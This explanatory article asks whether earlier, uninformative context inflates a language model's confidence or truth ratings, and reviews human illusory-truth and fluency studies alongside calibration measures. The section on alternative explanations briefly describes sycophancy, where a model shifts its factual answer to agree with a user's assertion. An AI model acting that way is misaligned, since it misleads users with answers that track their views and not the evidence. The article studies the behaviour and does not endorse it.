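# Does familiarity from earlier context raise a language model's confidence and its belief that a claim is true?

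## Familiarity, confidence and truth: what the question means

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, even when seeing it gave them no reason to believe it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and they usually explain it by saying that familiar statements are easier to read and that readers take this ease as a sign of truth. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, base each reply on the conversation so far. The question is whether earlier text can raise a model's confidence, or its rating of a claim's truth, without providing any evidence.

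Suppose a user pastes forty trivia statements into a chat and asks the model to correct the spelling. The user explains that a program drew them at random from a bank of true and false statements. One of them is "Osorno is in Chile". Twenty messages later, after discussing other topics, the user asks how likely it is that Osorno is in Chile, and the model answers 80%. In a fresh conversation, it answers 65%. The spelling task gave the model no evidence about where Osorno is, so why is its answer 15 points higher?

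### Ease and misattribution in people

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person perceives, reads or recalls something. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, treat it as something the person feels. Repetition increases fluency, but so do sharp print, rhyme and a simple layout, and they all produce much the same feeling. Schwarz (2013), in *Metacognition*, a review of how people judge their own thinking, concludes that people are very sensitive to the feeling but not to its source, and that they settle on the first plausible explanation that comes to mind.

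Misattribution is the error of taking a feeling or signal produced by one cause as a sign of something else. In one experiment that Reber and Unkelbach describe, people more often called statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" true when the words stood out strongly from the background, though print contrast has no bearing on where Osorno is. The error tends to disappear when people identify the real cause. Schwarz reports that readers who realize that a hard font is slowing them down stop letting the difficulty affect their opinion of the text, even though it is still just as hard to read.

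Repetition can also raise belief without any misattribution. A person may remember hearing a claim and infer, rightly or wrongly, that the earlier hearing supports it. Reber and Unkelbach distinguish this from the case in which the person does not recognize the claim and relies only on how easy it is to process. *Illusory implications* contrasts the fluency account with an older proposal that people believe any idea they entertain until they make the effort to reject it. On that view, a repeated claim could gain credence without any feeling of ease.

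A claim that is easier to take in does not always seem truer. Volunteers who had practiced on easy-to-read falsehoods and hard-to-read truths later judged hard-to-read statements truer. People seem to learn from the statements around them whether ease signals truth or falsehood, so there is no reason to assume in advance that a model would treat familiarity as a sign of truth.

### What a model has in place of a feeling

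A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software then picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. The model's context window is the text available to it at one time (instructions, the user's messages, documents, its own earlier replies).

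A claim can therefore be familiar to a model from its training or from its context window. During training, developers use an enormous body of text to adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. A claim that occurs often in that text can affect the parameters, and the effect persists in every later conversation. Familiarity from context, the kind the spelling list creates, involves no change to the parameters, and its influence normally ends with the conversation.

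The comparison with people is already imperfect here. Someone who has forgotten where they met a claim has lost the information that would correct the mistake. The model still has the exact words and the user's remark about the random draw for as long as the spelling list stays in the context window, though it may fail to use that remark.

No one has shown that a model feels ease. What researchers can measure is how well a model predicted a piece of text. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

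surprisal(wₜ) = −log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

With natural logarithms, a token that had probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one that had probability 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6. Perplexity turns the average over a text of N tokens back into a more intuitive number:

perplexity = exp[(1/N) × Σ surprisal(wₜ)]

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two tokens of a text, the average surprisal is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. When a sentence is repeated in a conversation, the model can usually predict its words much better the second time, so the perplexity falls. This fall is the nearest measurable counterpart to the ease people feel when they reread a sentence.

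Surprisal theory holds that people find text harder to process the less predictable it is, and *Lower Perplexity is Not Always Human-Like* (2021) expresses this difficulty as the same −log p. There is decent evidence for the connection. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) found that surprisal tended to account for people's reading ease better than the other measures tested. But according to *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), the match between models' surprisal and human reading times improves only up to about 2 billion tokens of training text, a tiny amount by current standards. Past that point, models become too good at predicting rare constructions to resemble human readers more closely.

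*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (Cotterell, 2026) raises the more basic objection that, under mild technical conditions, for any pattern of reading difficulty there is some language model whose surprisal fits it. The theory therefore predicts nothing until someone gives an independent reason for choosing a particular model to represent the reader. So it would be rash to equate low surprisal with fluency. An experimenter computes surprisal from a model's predictions, and a low value does not show that the model uses this predictability when a user asks whether a claim is true.

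The other candidate is a familiarity signal, which is any internal trace, in a person or a model, that differs between things encountered before and new things. In a model, it would be a pattern in the activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Researchers can look for such patterns with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations, or they can change the activations and see whether the output changes.

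Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, studied a related judgment, whether the model can answer a question. They corrupted the subject of a factual question, then restored the original activations one layer at a time to see which layers brought back the model's yes-or-no judgment. In the Qwen2.5 family of open models, recovery was strongest about two-thirds of the way through the layers, whereas earlier work had located the facts at around one-third. This suggests that a model's judgment about its knowledge is partly separate from the knowledge, so the judgment could go wrong on its own. But a signal that a question is answerable is not necessarily a signal that something is familiar, and Fu and colleagues do not claim that their models reproduce the human process.

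### Measuring a model's confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model how sure it is. Verbalized confidence is what the model then states in words or numbers, such as "I'm 70% sure". Token-probability confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. On a multiple-choice question, for example, an experimenter reads off the probability of the token "B". For open questions, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had a model propose an answer and then took the probability it assigned to that answer being true, which they called P(True).

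A feeling of knowing, by contrast, is a judgment made before answering. To measure it, Fu and colleagues put the question "Can you answer this question correctly?" and computed

J = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

If "yes" has probability 0.45 and "no" has 0.15, with the rest spread over other tokens, J is 0.75.

These measures can give different results. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, report that token probabilities consistently separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. The measures can also be about different things. Kadavath and colleagues distinguish whether a proposed answer is correct, which is a fact about the world, from whether the model can answer the question, which is a fact about the model. Earlier exposure could change one measure without changing the other, so a finding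 about truth ratings may not hold for confidence.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Two summary measures of calibration behave differently, as this invented example shows. A model answers 100 questions in a fresh conversation, then again after an irrelevant exposure that raises its confidence in every answer by ten percentage points but changes none of the answers.

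| Questions | Correct | Confidence, fresh | Confidence after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 50 | 70% | 60% | 70% |

The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy on the same questions. Accuracy is 75% throughout, so the gap goes from 0 to 10 points. Expected calibration error, the summary most common in computer science, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the absolute differences:

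ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. With each row as a bin, it is 10 points before the exposure (two errors of 10) and 10 points after it (one of 20 and one of 0). An experimenter who reported only this figure would miss the whole effect. The ranking of the questions has not changed either, so a test of whether confidence tells right answers from wrong ones would miss it too.

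### When a rise counts as spillover

Spillover is a rise in confidence or judged truth caused by earlier exposure that gave no evidence for the claim. For a model to be doing what people do when they misread ease, three conditions have to hold:

- The earlier exposure changes a signal in the model, such as surprisal or a pattern of activations.
- That signal changes the judgment.
- The exposure carried no evidence for the claim.

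Lower perplexity on a repeated sentence shows only that a signal changed, and higher ratings after repetition show that the judgment changed but not how. To test whether the signal affects the judgment, an experimenter has to alter the signal while keeping the text's meaning fixed, and see whether the judgment changes too.

Bayes' rule makes the condition about evidence exact:

odds after exposure = odds before × P(exposure | claim true) / P(exposure | claim false)

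The random draw gave "Osorno is in Chile" the same chance of landing on the list whether it was true or false. The ratio of those chances is 1, so the claim's appearance on the list should not change the odds that it is true. If the list had come from a source in which a true claim was three times as likely to appear as a false one, a model that started at 50% should have moved to 75%. Reber and Unkelbach similarly use Bayes' theorem to defend human reliance on fluency, arguing that ease is a reliable cue to truth if most of the statements a person has met are true. Even if relying on fluency works over a lifetime of reading, it can mislead on a list drawn at random.

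Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a model's change of answer should be judged by the support available at the time, since the model cannot see the correct answer. By that standard the extra 15 points are a mistake, even though Osorno is in Chile and the change was in the right direction.

Other explanations could produce the same 15 points, and the most common is that the model is legitimately updating on context. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, and the predicted probability rose, as it should, when the researchers supplied relevant source material. If the user had not mentioned the random draw, the model might reasonably have guessed that people mostly paste in true statements. A fair test has to give the model no reason to make that guess, which is harder than it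 looks because almost any text is weak evidence of something.

The model may instead defer to the user, agreeing with a claim because it takes the user to believe it. This is sycophancy if the model would otherwise have given a different answer. Sycophancy and updating are not sharply distinct. Shapira and colleagues regard deference on factual questions as updating that gives too much weight to a user's bare assertion. In both cases, the model responds to somebody having vouched for the claim. An experimenter can vary who makes the claim, or have nobody assert it, as in the spelling task.

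A model's truth ratings can also rise because its ratings in general drift upward. In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin and colleagues (2023) distinguish an illusory truth effect from an "illusory rating" effect by collecting ratings of other attributes as well. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) do the same with importance, sentiment and interest. They interpret a uniform rise as a mere-exposure effect, the human tendency to give higher ratings of several kinds to things met repeatedly. Such a rise could still come from familiarity, but not from a special link between familiarity and truth. If new claims also score higher late in a long chat, exposure to the particular claim doesn't explain the rise. Bouleimen and colleagues control for this by having the model rate repeated and unseen statements in the same context window.

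### Honest reports of a distorted confidence

Here, honesty means reporting one's actual confidence. Kadavath and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include truthfulness and calibration as well. The narrower sense is close to what Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, call faithful calibration, a match between the uncertainty a model expresses and its internal uncertainty.

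A model can report its confidence honestly and still be miscalibrated. Suppose its internal confidence is 80% on a set of questions of which it gets 60% right. If it reports 80%, it is honest but overconfident. If it reports 60%, the report is well calibrated but does not match its internal confidence. If spillover raised the internal confidence, an honest report would be miscalibrated, and training the model to report its internal state more faithfully would not help. If the exposure raised only the stated confidence, the report would no longer match the internal confidence, and such training might help.

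All this assumes that a model has an actual level of confidence to report. Liu and colleagues note the view that models have no real metacognition and that their apparent self-assessment is a by-product of patterns in the training text. Researchers use token probabilities, or the agreement among repeated answers, as proxies for confidence. These proxies are imperfect, and earlier context can shift them too.

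## When people mistake an earlier encounter for knowledge

In 1993 the psychologists Colleen Kelley and Stephen Lindsay tested whether having recently read an answer makes people surer of it. In *Remembering Mistaken for Knowing*, they had people read a list before taking a general-knowledge quiz. For each question, the list contained the right answer, a related wrong answer or something unrelated. If the quiz asked for Buffalo Bill's surname, the right answer was Cody and a related wrong one was Hickok, the surname of Wild Bill. People gave the answers they had read more often, faster and with more confidence, whether those answers were right or wrong. Kelley and Lindsay concluded that people base their confidence partly on how easily an answer comes to mind.

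The wrong answers matter most here, because reading "Hickok" can't give people a good reason to feel surer by reminding them of something they know, as reading "Cody" might. People might still have remembered the list and assumed that it contained the right answers, so Kelley and Lindsay warned some participants that it included wrong ones. The effect persisted. The warning may not rule out that inference completely, because a list with some right answers is still a reasonable place to look for one. A stricter test needs a list on which an item's presence is evidence that it is wrong.

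### Names that became famous overnight

In *Becoming Famous Overnight*, Jacoby, Brown and colleagues (1989) made such a list from the names of unknown people, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. Students read the names aloud, believing that the experimenters were studying their pronunciation. Half of the names appeared once and half four times. The students then judged whether each name in a new set was famous. This set mixed the names they had read with new unfamous names and mildly famous ones, such as Roger Bannister. Twelve students did this immediately and another twelve a day later. The experimenters reminded both groups that every name they had read aloud was unfamous, so anyone who remembered reading a name knew it was not famous.

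| Type of name | Called famous, immediate test | Called famous, a day later |
|---|---|---|
| Famous | 64% | 55% |
| Unfamous, new | 21% | 8% |
| Unfamous, read once | 12% | 16% |
| Unfamous, read four times | 3% | 8% |

On the immediate test, students were less likely to call a name famous if they had read it earlier, because they could remember the list and knew that the names on it weren't famous. A day later, they judged names they had read once to be famous twice as often as new names. The names still seemed familiar, but the students had more trouble remembering why.

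The students showed a smaller overnight change than the paper's title suggests. The share of names read once that were judged famous rose only from 12% to 16%. The share for new names fell by much more, because the students tested a day later were more reluctant to call anyone famous. The evidence for false fame is therefore the gap between old and new names on the second day, in a group of twelve students. Jacoby and colleagues describe the evidence for an absolute rise as weak. Names read four times showed no false fame relative to new names. More repetition presumably made a name more familiar, but it also made the list easier to remember.

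Their second experiment showed that people can make the same mistake without a day's delay. The list had 150 names, and only 15 of the 120 names on the fame test came from it, so the students had little reason to keep the list in mind. Sixteen students who judged only fame called 38% of the unfamous names from the list famous, against 32% of the new ones. Another sixteen also had to say, after each fame judgment, whether the name had been on the list. They called 20% of the unfamous names from the list famous, and 23% of the new ones.

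The students who answered both questions had read the same kind of list as the others and waited no longer. Jacoby and colleagues infer that people often make this error because they don't check where the familiarity came from, even when they could. Checking also takes time. Students who had to report the source took 1.92 seconds to reject an old name and 1.69 seconds to reject a new one.

Checking could roughly account for the difference, even though these students recognized only a quarter of the old names as old. If familiarity had again added six points to the 23% for new names, the students would have called 29% of the old names famous. Rejecting a quarter of those would bring the figure down to about 22%, close to the 20% observed.

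In both experiments, volunteers who remembered reading a name on the list could tell from that whether it was famous. In the third, half the names on the list were famous, so having read a name on it was no evidence either way, as with the random draw in the spelling task. Jacoby and colleagues explained this to sixteen volunteers and told them to ignore any memory of the list. The volunteers still called 74% of the famous names on the list famous, compared with 63% of the famous names that weren't on it. For unfamous names, the figures were 32% and 23%.

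This is a fairly pure case of spillover, because the exposure produced an increase of about ten points even though the volunteers knew it was uninformative. Remembering the list didn't help them much. To correct for it, they would have needed to know how familiar each name would have seemed if they hadn't just read it, and people have no direct way to find that out. The experiment had no comparison group without the instruction to ignore the list, so it doesn't show whether the instruction reduced the effect.

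### What happens when people notice the cause

Larry Jacoby and Kevin Whitehouse, also in 1989, reduced the interval between exposure and judgment from a day to a fraction of a second. People studied some words and then took a recognition test, in which they said whether they had studied each test word. Just before each test word appeared, a word flashed on the screen. Bernstein (2005) illustrates the comparison between matching and different words with "duck" flashed before "duck" and "ring" flashed before "duck".

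Flashing a word that matched the test word made people more likely to say they had studied the test word, including when they hadn't, if the flash was so brief that they did not seem to notice it. A match made them less likely to say so when the flash lasted long enough for them to read the word.

Jacoby and Whitehouse explained the reversal as discounting. In both cases the flashed "duck" makes the second "duck" easier to read, and the person looks for a reason. For someone who didn't notice the flash, the only obvious reason is that the word was on the study list. Someone who did notice it has a better explanation and doesn't treat the ease as a sign of having studied the word. Readers who realize that a hard font is slowing them down correct for it in much the same way.

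However, discounting does not restore the judgment people would have made without the flash. *Awareness, False Recognition, and the Jacoby-Whitehouse Effect*, a replication, found the same reversal, but after the longer flashes people said they recognized fewer of the studied words as well as fewer of the new ones. They discounted even the familiarity that came from studying the list, since knowing that a flash made a word feel more familiar doesn't tell a person how much of the feeling it caused.

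The role of noticing is less certain than the reversal. *Awareness, False Recognition, and the Jacoby-Whitehouse Effect* also reports that the short flashes were not really invisible, since people did far better than chance at judging whether the two words matched. As one alternative explanation, it proposes that a longer flash makes people more likely to perceive the two words as a group. Higham and Vokey (2000), in *Judgment heuristics and recognition memory*, tested the discounting account more directly. If it is right, people who correctly identify the flashed word should be less inclined to say they studied the test word than people who misidentify it, but the results contradicted this prediction. Discounting is still a plausible explanation for why longer flashes reverse the effect, but identifying the earlier word is not always enough to produce it.

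### A familiar question can seem like a known answer

In the experiments so far, people had already encountered the item they were judging or might give as an answer. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, tested whether a familiar question can have a similar effect. They gave people unfamiliar arithmetic problems, such as 23 × 27, and repeated some often enough for people to learn the answers. Each time, before answering, people had to decide quickly whether to retrieve the answer from memory or calculate it. Reder and Ritter used the decision to retrieve as a measure of people's feeling of knowing.

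*To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (Schunn, Reder and colleagues, 1997), a follow-up, describes how the task separated the decision to retrieve or calculate from the answer itself. People had 850 milliseconds to choose, too little time to retrieve the answer first. They then had 1.4 seconds to begin answering if they chose to retrieve, or 20 seconds if they chose to calculate. The payoffs heavily rewarded correct retrievals that met the deadline, so people had good reason to choose retrieval when it would work.

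People were usually right about whether they could retrieve an answer. But when Reder and Ritter independently varied how often people saw a problem's parts and how often they saw the complete problem, the feeling of knowing depended on how often they had seen the parts. Reder and Ritter also switched the operator in problems people had seen, changing multiplication to addition or the reverse. People had not learned the answers to these altered problems, yet they were as likely to think they could retrieve them as they were with the originals.

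To test whether the feeling of knowing came from mistaking an altered problem for the original and starting to retrieve the old answer, Schunn and colleagues included problems that people saw often but seldom answered. On five of every seven appearances, the screen cleared as soon as the person had chosen whether to retrieve the answer, and no answer followed. People knew the answers to 9.6% of these problems, against 25.9% of the ordinary ones. But when Schunn and colleagues compared problems that people had spent equal amounts of time on, they found no difference in how often people chose to retrieve. It is hard to see how starting to retrieve an answer could explain this, because people often had no answer to retrieve.

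Schunn and colleagues also built a computer model that reproduces the choices from familiarity alone. The model stores a record of each problem, whose strength depends on when the person met it:

strength = c × Σ tᵢ^(−d)

Here tᵢ is the number of trials since the i-th encounter, c is 5 and d is 0.175. A problem last seen one trial ago, and before that ten and twenty trials ago, has a strength of about 11.3, compared with 5 for a problem whose only appearance was on the previous trial. When a problem comes up, its two numbers and its operator also send activation to every stored problem that contains them. The probability of choosing to retrieve is then

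P(retrieve) = N[(A − T) / σ]

where A is the activation of the most active stored problem, T is the person's threshold, σ is 45 and N is the cumulative normal distribution. If A equals T, the person chooses to retrieve half the time, and if A is 45 units higher, they do so 84% of the time.

The second formula doesn't include whether the person knows the answer. A problem with a switched operator still activates the stored original through both of its numbers, so the model predicts a feeling of knowing for that problem too. The model is therefore a useful example of how a familiarity signal can affect a judgment directly. Its fit to people's choices shows that such a mechanism would be enough to produce them, but not that people use it.

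Later work supports parts of this account. Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009), in *Knowing we know before we know*, repeated the task while recording electrical activity from the scalp. Activity differed between accurate retrievals and calculations 180 to 280 milliseconds after the problem appeared. The timing suggests a rapid assessment of the problem rather than a search for its answer. However, they included too few switched-operator problems to analyze this early activity for them, so the study provides little evidence about the mistaken cases.

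Schwartz and Metcalfe, in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, found the same separation with word pairs. Rating the pleasantness of a cue word beforehand raised people's feeling of knowing for its partner without improving their recall. Generating the partner instead of reading it improved recall but didn't change the feeling of knowing. People made these judgments after they had failed to recall an item, which is later in the process than Reder and Ritter's rapid choices. In a further experiment with general-information questions, earlier exposure to the answer did raise the feeling of knowing, so familiarity with the question can't be the only cause.

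Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, reconcile the findings by proposing that familiarity with the question affects the feeling of knowing early, and that what people can bring to mind about the answer affects it later, but only if the question seemed familiar enough to make them search.

### Claiming to have known it already

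Repetition can also make people claim that they knew a fact before an experiment began. For *Illusions of knowledge due to mere repetition*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2024) ran four preregistered experiments with 773 people in total. Participants read trivia statements, then saw them again among new ones and said whether they had known each statement before the experiment. In all four experiments, they said they had already known the repeated statements more often than the new ones.

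The participants also supplied sources for this supposed knowledge. Repetition also made them more likely to claim they had already known that a false statement was false. A general tendency to agree with repeated statements does not easily explain this last result, because the participants were rejecting the statements. It looks more like they confused what they had read a short while ago with what they had known for years.

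Stump, Voss and Rummel (2024) report in *The illusory certainty* that people are more confident when they judge the truth of a repeated statement than when they judge a new one, and argue that this happens whether or not the statement is true. This differs from the illusory truth effect because a person can become more confident that a statement is false.

Saniz Balderrama, Eskenazi and Oğuz Taşbaş (2024), in *The Effects of Repetition on Truth Judgments and Confidence*, found that repetition doesn't always raise judged truth and confidence together. Participants watched a video and then judged statements about it that they had seen zero, one or four times. For true statements, repetition raised both judged truth and confidence. For false statements, it raised only confidence. For statements that couldn't be checked against the video, it raised only judged truth. Greater confidence about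 a false statement therefore doesn't necessarily mean greater belief in it, since some participants may have become surer that it was false.

### Two predictions

If a system treats familiarity as knowledge, earlier exposure to an answer should raise its confidence in that answer even when it is wrong. The clearest evidence in people comes from Kelley and Lindsay's results with related wrong answers. Higher confidence in right answers isn't enough to show this effect, because the exposure may have helped the system recall them. A general confidence rating also doesn't distinguish between becoming surer that a claim is true and becoming surer that it is false.

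The system's confidence should also fall back when it recognizes where the familiarity came from. In people, this depends on what the source implies. Students who remembered seeing a name on a list of only unfamous names could reject it outright, but volunteers who knew that half the names on their list were famous still showed the effect. A system that stays overconfident after identifying a neutral source could therefore be making the same mistake as those volunteers. If its confidence does not fall even after it identifies a source that rules the claim out, the reason cannot be that it forgot where it saw the claim.

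## Repeated statements and judged truth in people

The first evidence that people rate repeated statements as truer came from Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*. They gave volunteers 60 plausible statements about politics, sports, the arts and other subjects, and asked how certain they were that each was true or false. Some statements were true, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and others were false, such as "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials". The researchers ran three sessions, two weeks apart, and repeated only some of the statements in every session.

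Ratings rose for the repeated statements, both true and false, and stayed the same for the others. If the volunteers had looked up the answers between sessions, their ratings of the false statements should have fallen. If they had become more generous raters over the month, their ratings of the unrepeated statements should have risen too.

### How much repetition adds

Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, pooled 51 studies of the effect and measured it in two ways. The first compares people's ratings of the same statement at the first and second encounters, and judged truth rose by 0.39 standard deviations on average. The second compares repeated statements with new ones in the same test, and the repeated ones were rated truer by 0.50 standard deviations on average. By the usual conventions in psychology, these are small-to-medium and medium effects. The second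 measure is more common, partly because the first requires people to judge a statement's truth when they first see it, which can change the effect.

Most of those experiments repeated a statement only once or twice. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) repeated statements up to 27 times. In the first session, people rated how interesting they found trivia statements such as "The gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days". A week later, they rated the truth of those statements and of new ones, from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful). The two experiments had 51 and 57 participants.

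| Times shown in first session | Mean truth rating, experiment 1 | Mean truth rating, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (new) | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In both of Hassan and Barber's experiments, a single earlier showing produced about half of the total rise in truth ratings. They describe the curve as logarithmic, and a logarithmic scale did fit the ratings better than a straight line. But on their scale, going from one showing to three should add as much as going from none to one, and it added less than half as much. The first showing therefore seems to matter even more than a logarithmic curve implies. They found no significant increase beyond nine showings. They used only true statements, so the curve for falsehoods could be different, although earlier experiments had found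 similar gains for unknown truths and falsehoods.

In *The trajectory of truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) tested people immediately, a day, a week and a month after exposure. Participants rated repeated statements as truer than new ones at every interval (4.52 against 4.14 overall), but the difference shrank as the delay grew.

### Known facts and absurd claims

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made people more likely to accept even statements that contradict common knowledge, such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth". Psychologists had long assumed that repetition affects only claims whose truth people don't know.

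The participants may not have known the facts well. Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, point out that a falsehood could count as "known" if as few as 60% of a separate group had responded to it correctly. Fazio and colleagues also checked each participant's own knowledge by asking them to choose between the true and false versions of a statement. That is probably easier than rejecting the false version when it appears alone, because the true version helps people remember the fact.

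The effect of repetition is harder to detect for claims that almost everyone rejects. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019), in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, tested statements ranging from absurd to obviously true. Repetition led people to answer "true" more often for moderately plausible statements, but the researchers could not detect an effect at either extreme. They argue that repetition increases belief by the same amount at every level of plausibility, and that a choice between "true" and "false" hides the increase at the extremes.

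Suppose belief in a claim varies among people along a bell curve, and people answer "true" when their belief passes some threshold. If repetition adds 0.3 standard deviations to everyone's belief, acceptance of a claim that 50% of people believe will rise to 62%. Acceptance of a claim that only 2.3% believe will rise to 4.5%, a change that an ordinary experiment could easily miss. *Modeling the Link between the Plausibility of Statements and the Illusory Truth Effect* (Aktepe and Heck, 2024) fitted formal versions of this idea to data from two earlier studies. The results differed between the studies but were broadly compatible with repetition adding a constant amount to belief.

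Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, found the hidden effect by using a finer scale. They showed 232 people eight highly implausible statements five times each, then had them rate these and eight new ones from −50 (definitely false) to 50 (definitely true). One statement was "Elephants run faster than cheetahs". The average rating was −43.57 for new statements and −41.21 for repeated ones. Repetition therefore added about two points on a 100-point scale, and people still thought the statements were false.

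About half of the participants rated the repeated statements as truer than new ones, 28% rated them as less true, and the rest showed no difference. Lacassagne and colleagues take this as a sign that some people are less prone to the effect than others. That may be true, but each person's score came from only sixteen statements, so a fair number would have rated the repeated statements lower by chance.

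### Does knowledge or fluency come first?

The 2015 experiments also compared two models of how people decide. In the knowledge-first model, a person searches memory for the relevant fact and relies on ease only if the search fails. In the fluency-first model, ease can produce the answer "true" straight away, and the person consults their knowledge only if it doesn't. For a false statement, the two models give:

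knowledge first: P("true") = (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

fluency first: P("true") = F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

K is the probability of retrieving the relevant knowledge, F is the probability that ease of processing leads to the answer "true", and G is the probability of guessing "true" when neither knowledge nor ease determines the answer. Suppose that K is 0.9 and G is 0.5 for a false statement. If repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.2, the knowledge-first model predicts that "true" answers will rise from 5.5% to 6%, while the fluency-first model predicts a rise from 14.5% to 24%.

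The fluency-first model fitted the 2015 data better, but Shechter and Klauer found two problems with the comparison. In the original knowledge-first model, F and G appeared only in combination, so the data could not separate them. The model also assumed that people retrieve knowledge as easily for false statements as for true ones, although a true statement such as "Gliders have no engine" is a better reminder of the relevant fact than a false one such as "Helicopters have no engine". When Shechter and Klauer corrected both problems and reanalyzed seven earlier data sets, neither model fitted clearly better.

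They then ran two experiments for which the models should make different predictions. In the first, 198 people rated how interesting 60 statements were and afterward judged whether 120 statements, half of them repeated, were true or false. Repetition raised acceptance by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these answers well, while the fluency-first model fitted them poorly, even in a version that let repetition affect the fluency of implausible statements differently.

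The second experiment gave 126 students a cue before each statement. Some cues were helpful ("Helicopters require fuel while gliders do not") and others were irrelevant. Helpful cues made people much better at telling true from false, but did not reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fit the data better than the fluency-first model, although this time its predictions also differed significantly from the data. Both models predict that repetition will affect false statements more than true ones, but it affected true statements more.

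The newer evidence favors the knowledge-first model, in which repetition can still affect people who know a fact but fail to retrieve it. Participants in the first experiment were slightly more likely to accept even an implausible falsehood if they had seen it before.

### Judging, questioning and labeling

In most of these experiments, people first read the statements or rate how interesting they are. Asking them to judge truth during this first reading can remove the effect. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, had 527 people read 60 claims about products from invented brands. After about a minute of arithmetic, they rated the truth of those claims and 60 new ones, and judged the repeated claims truer. Another 519 people did the same but also rated each claim's truth when they first read it. In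 the final test, they rated old and new claims as about equally true.

Bell and colleagues suggest that people who judged truth in the first phase sometimes remembered their verdict and used it instead of relying on how easy the claim was to process. The ratings offer slight support for this. Some claims had been labeled "Advertising" in the first phase, and the group that had judged truth from the start later rated those claims as slightly less true. The label made no significant difference in the group that had only read the claims.

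The protection is temporary. In earlier work by Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder, the effect returned when a week passed between the two phases. Hasher and colleagues probably found the effect for the same reason, since their volunteers judged truth from the first session but had two weeks to forget their answers.

Presenting a claim as a question also reduces the effect of repetition on judged truth. In *"Questioning" the truth effect*, Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) compared statements such as "The largest lithium deposits in the world are located in Bolivia" with the same claims written as questions. During exposure, each participant saw only statements or only questions in the first two experiments, and a mixture of both in the third.

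| Experiment | Participants | Repetition effect, statements | Repetition effect, questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 325 | 1.04 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 235 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

The effects are in standard deviations. The effect of 0.24 in the first experiment was not statistically significant, but the larger experiments show that questions reduce the effect without eliminating it. In the second experiment, one group saw questions during exposure and ordinary statements in the test, and the effect was still much smaller than usual. The reduction must therefore come at least partly from how people process questions during exposure, and not just from the difficulty of rating a question's truth.

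Mattavelli and colleagues suggest that a question prompts people to think of alternatives, such as lithium deposits in Australia. Another possibility is that people treat a statement, but not a question, as a weak assertion by the experimenter. Part of the ordinary repetition effect would then come from trusting a source rather than from mistaking ease for truth. In the first two experiments, people answered repeated items faster than new ones, by similar amounts for statements and questions. If speed is a fair measure of ease, repetition made questions easier too, but people were less inclined to take that ease as a sign of truth.

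Results on judging truth when people first see a statement are not entirely consistent. Mattavelli and colleagues describe an experiment by Nadia Brashier and others in which checking facts during exposure removed the effect of repetition only when participants had relevant knowledge. The effect also disappeared in Bell's study, even though the brands were invented and participants couldn't have known anything about them. Perhaps people easily remember a judgment they made through an explicit rating, whatever they based it on.

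Labels and warnings vary in how well they counter the effect of repetition on judged truth. According to Bell and colleagues, the tag "disputed by 3rd party fact checkers" does not completely remove the effect for fake news headlines. In at least one study, warning people that a large share of the statements were false worked much better. Telling people about the effect and asking them to resist it has reduced it modestly.

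A label can also lose its effect once people forget it. In 2005, Ian Skurnik and colleagues reported that repeatedly telling older adults that a claim was false helped them remember that it was false at first, but made them more likely to remember it as true three days later. The repetition had made the claim familiar, and the memory of the label had faded. Later researchers have often failed to reproduce this backfire. Belief in a corrected claim tends to rise again over time, but usually not above its level before the correction.

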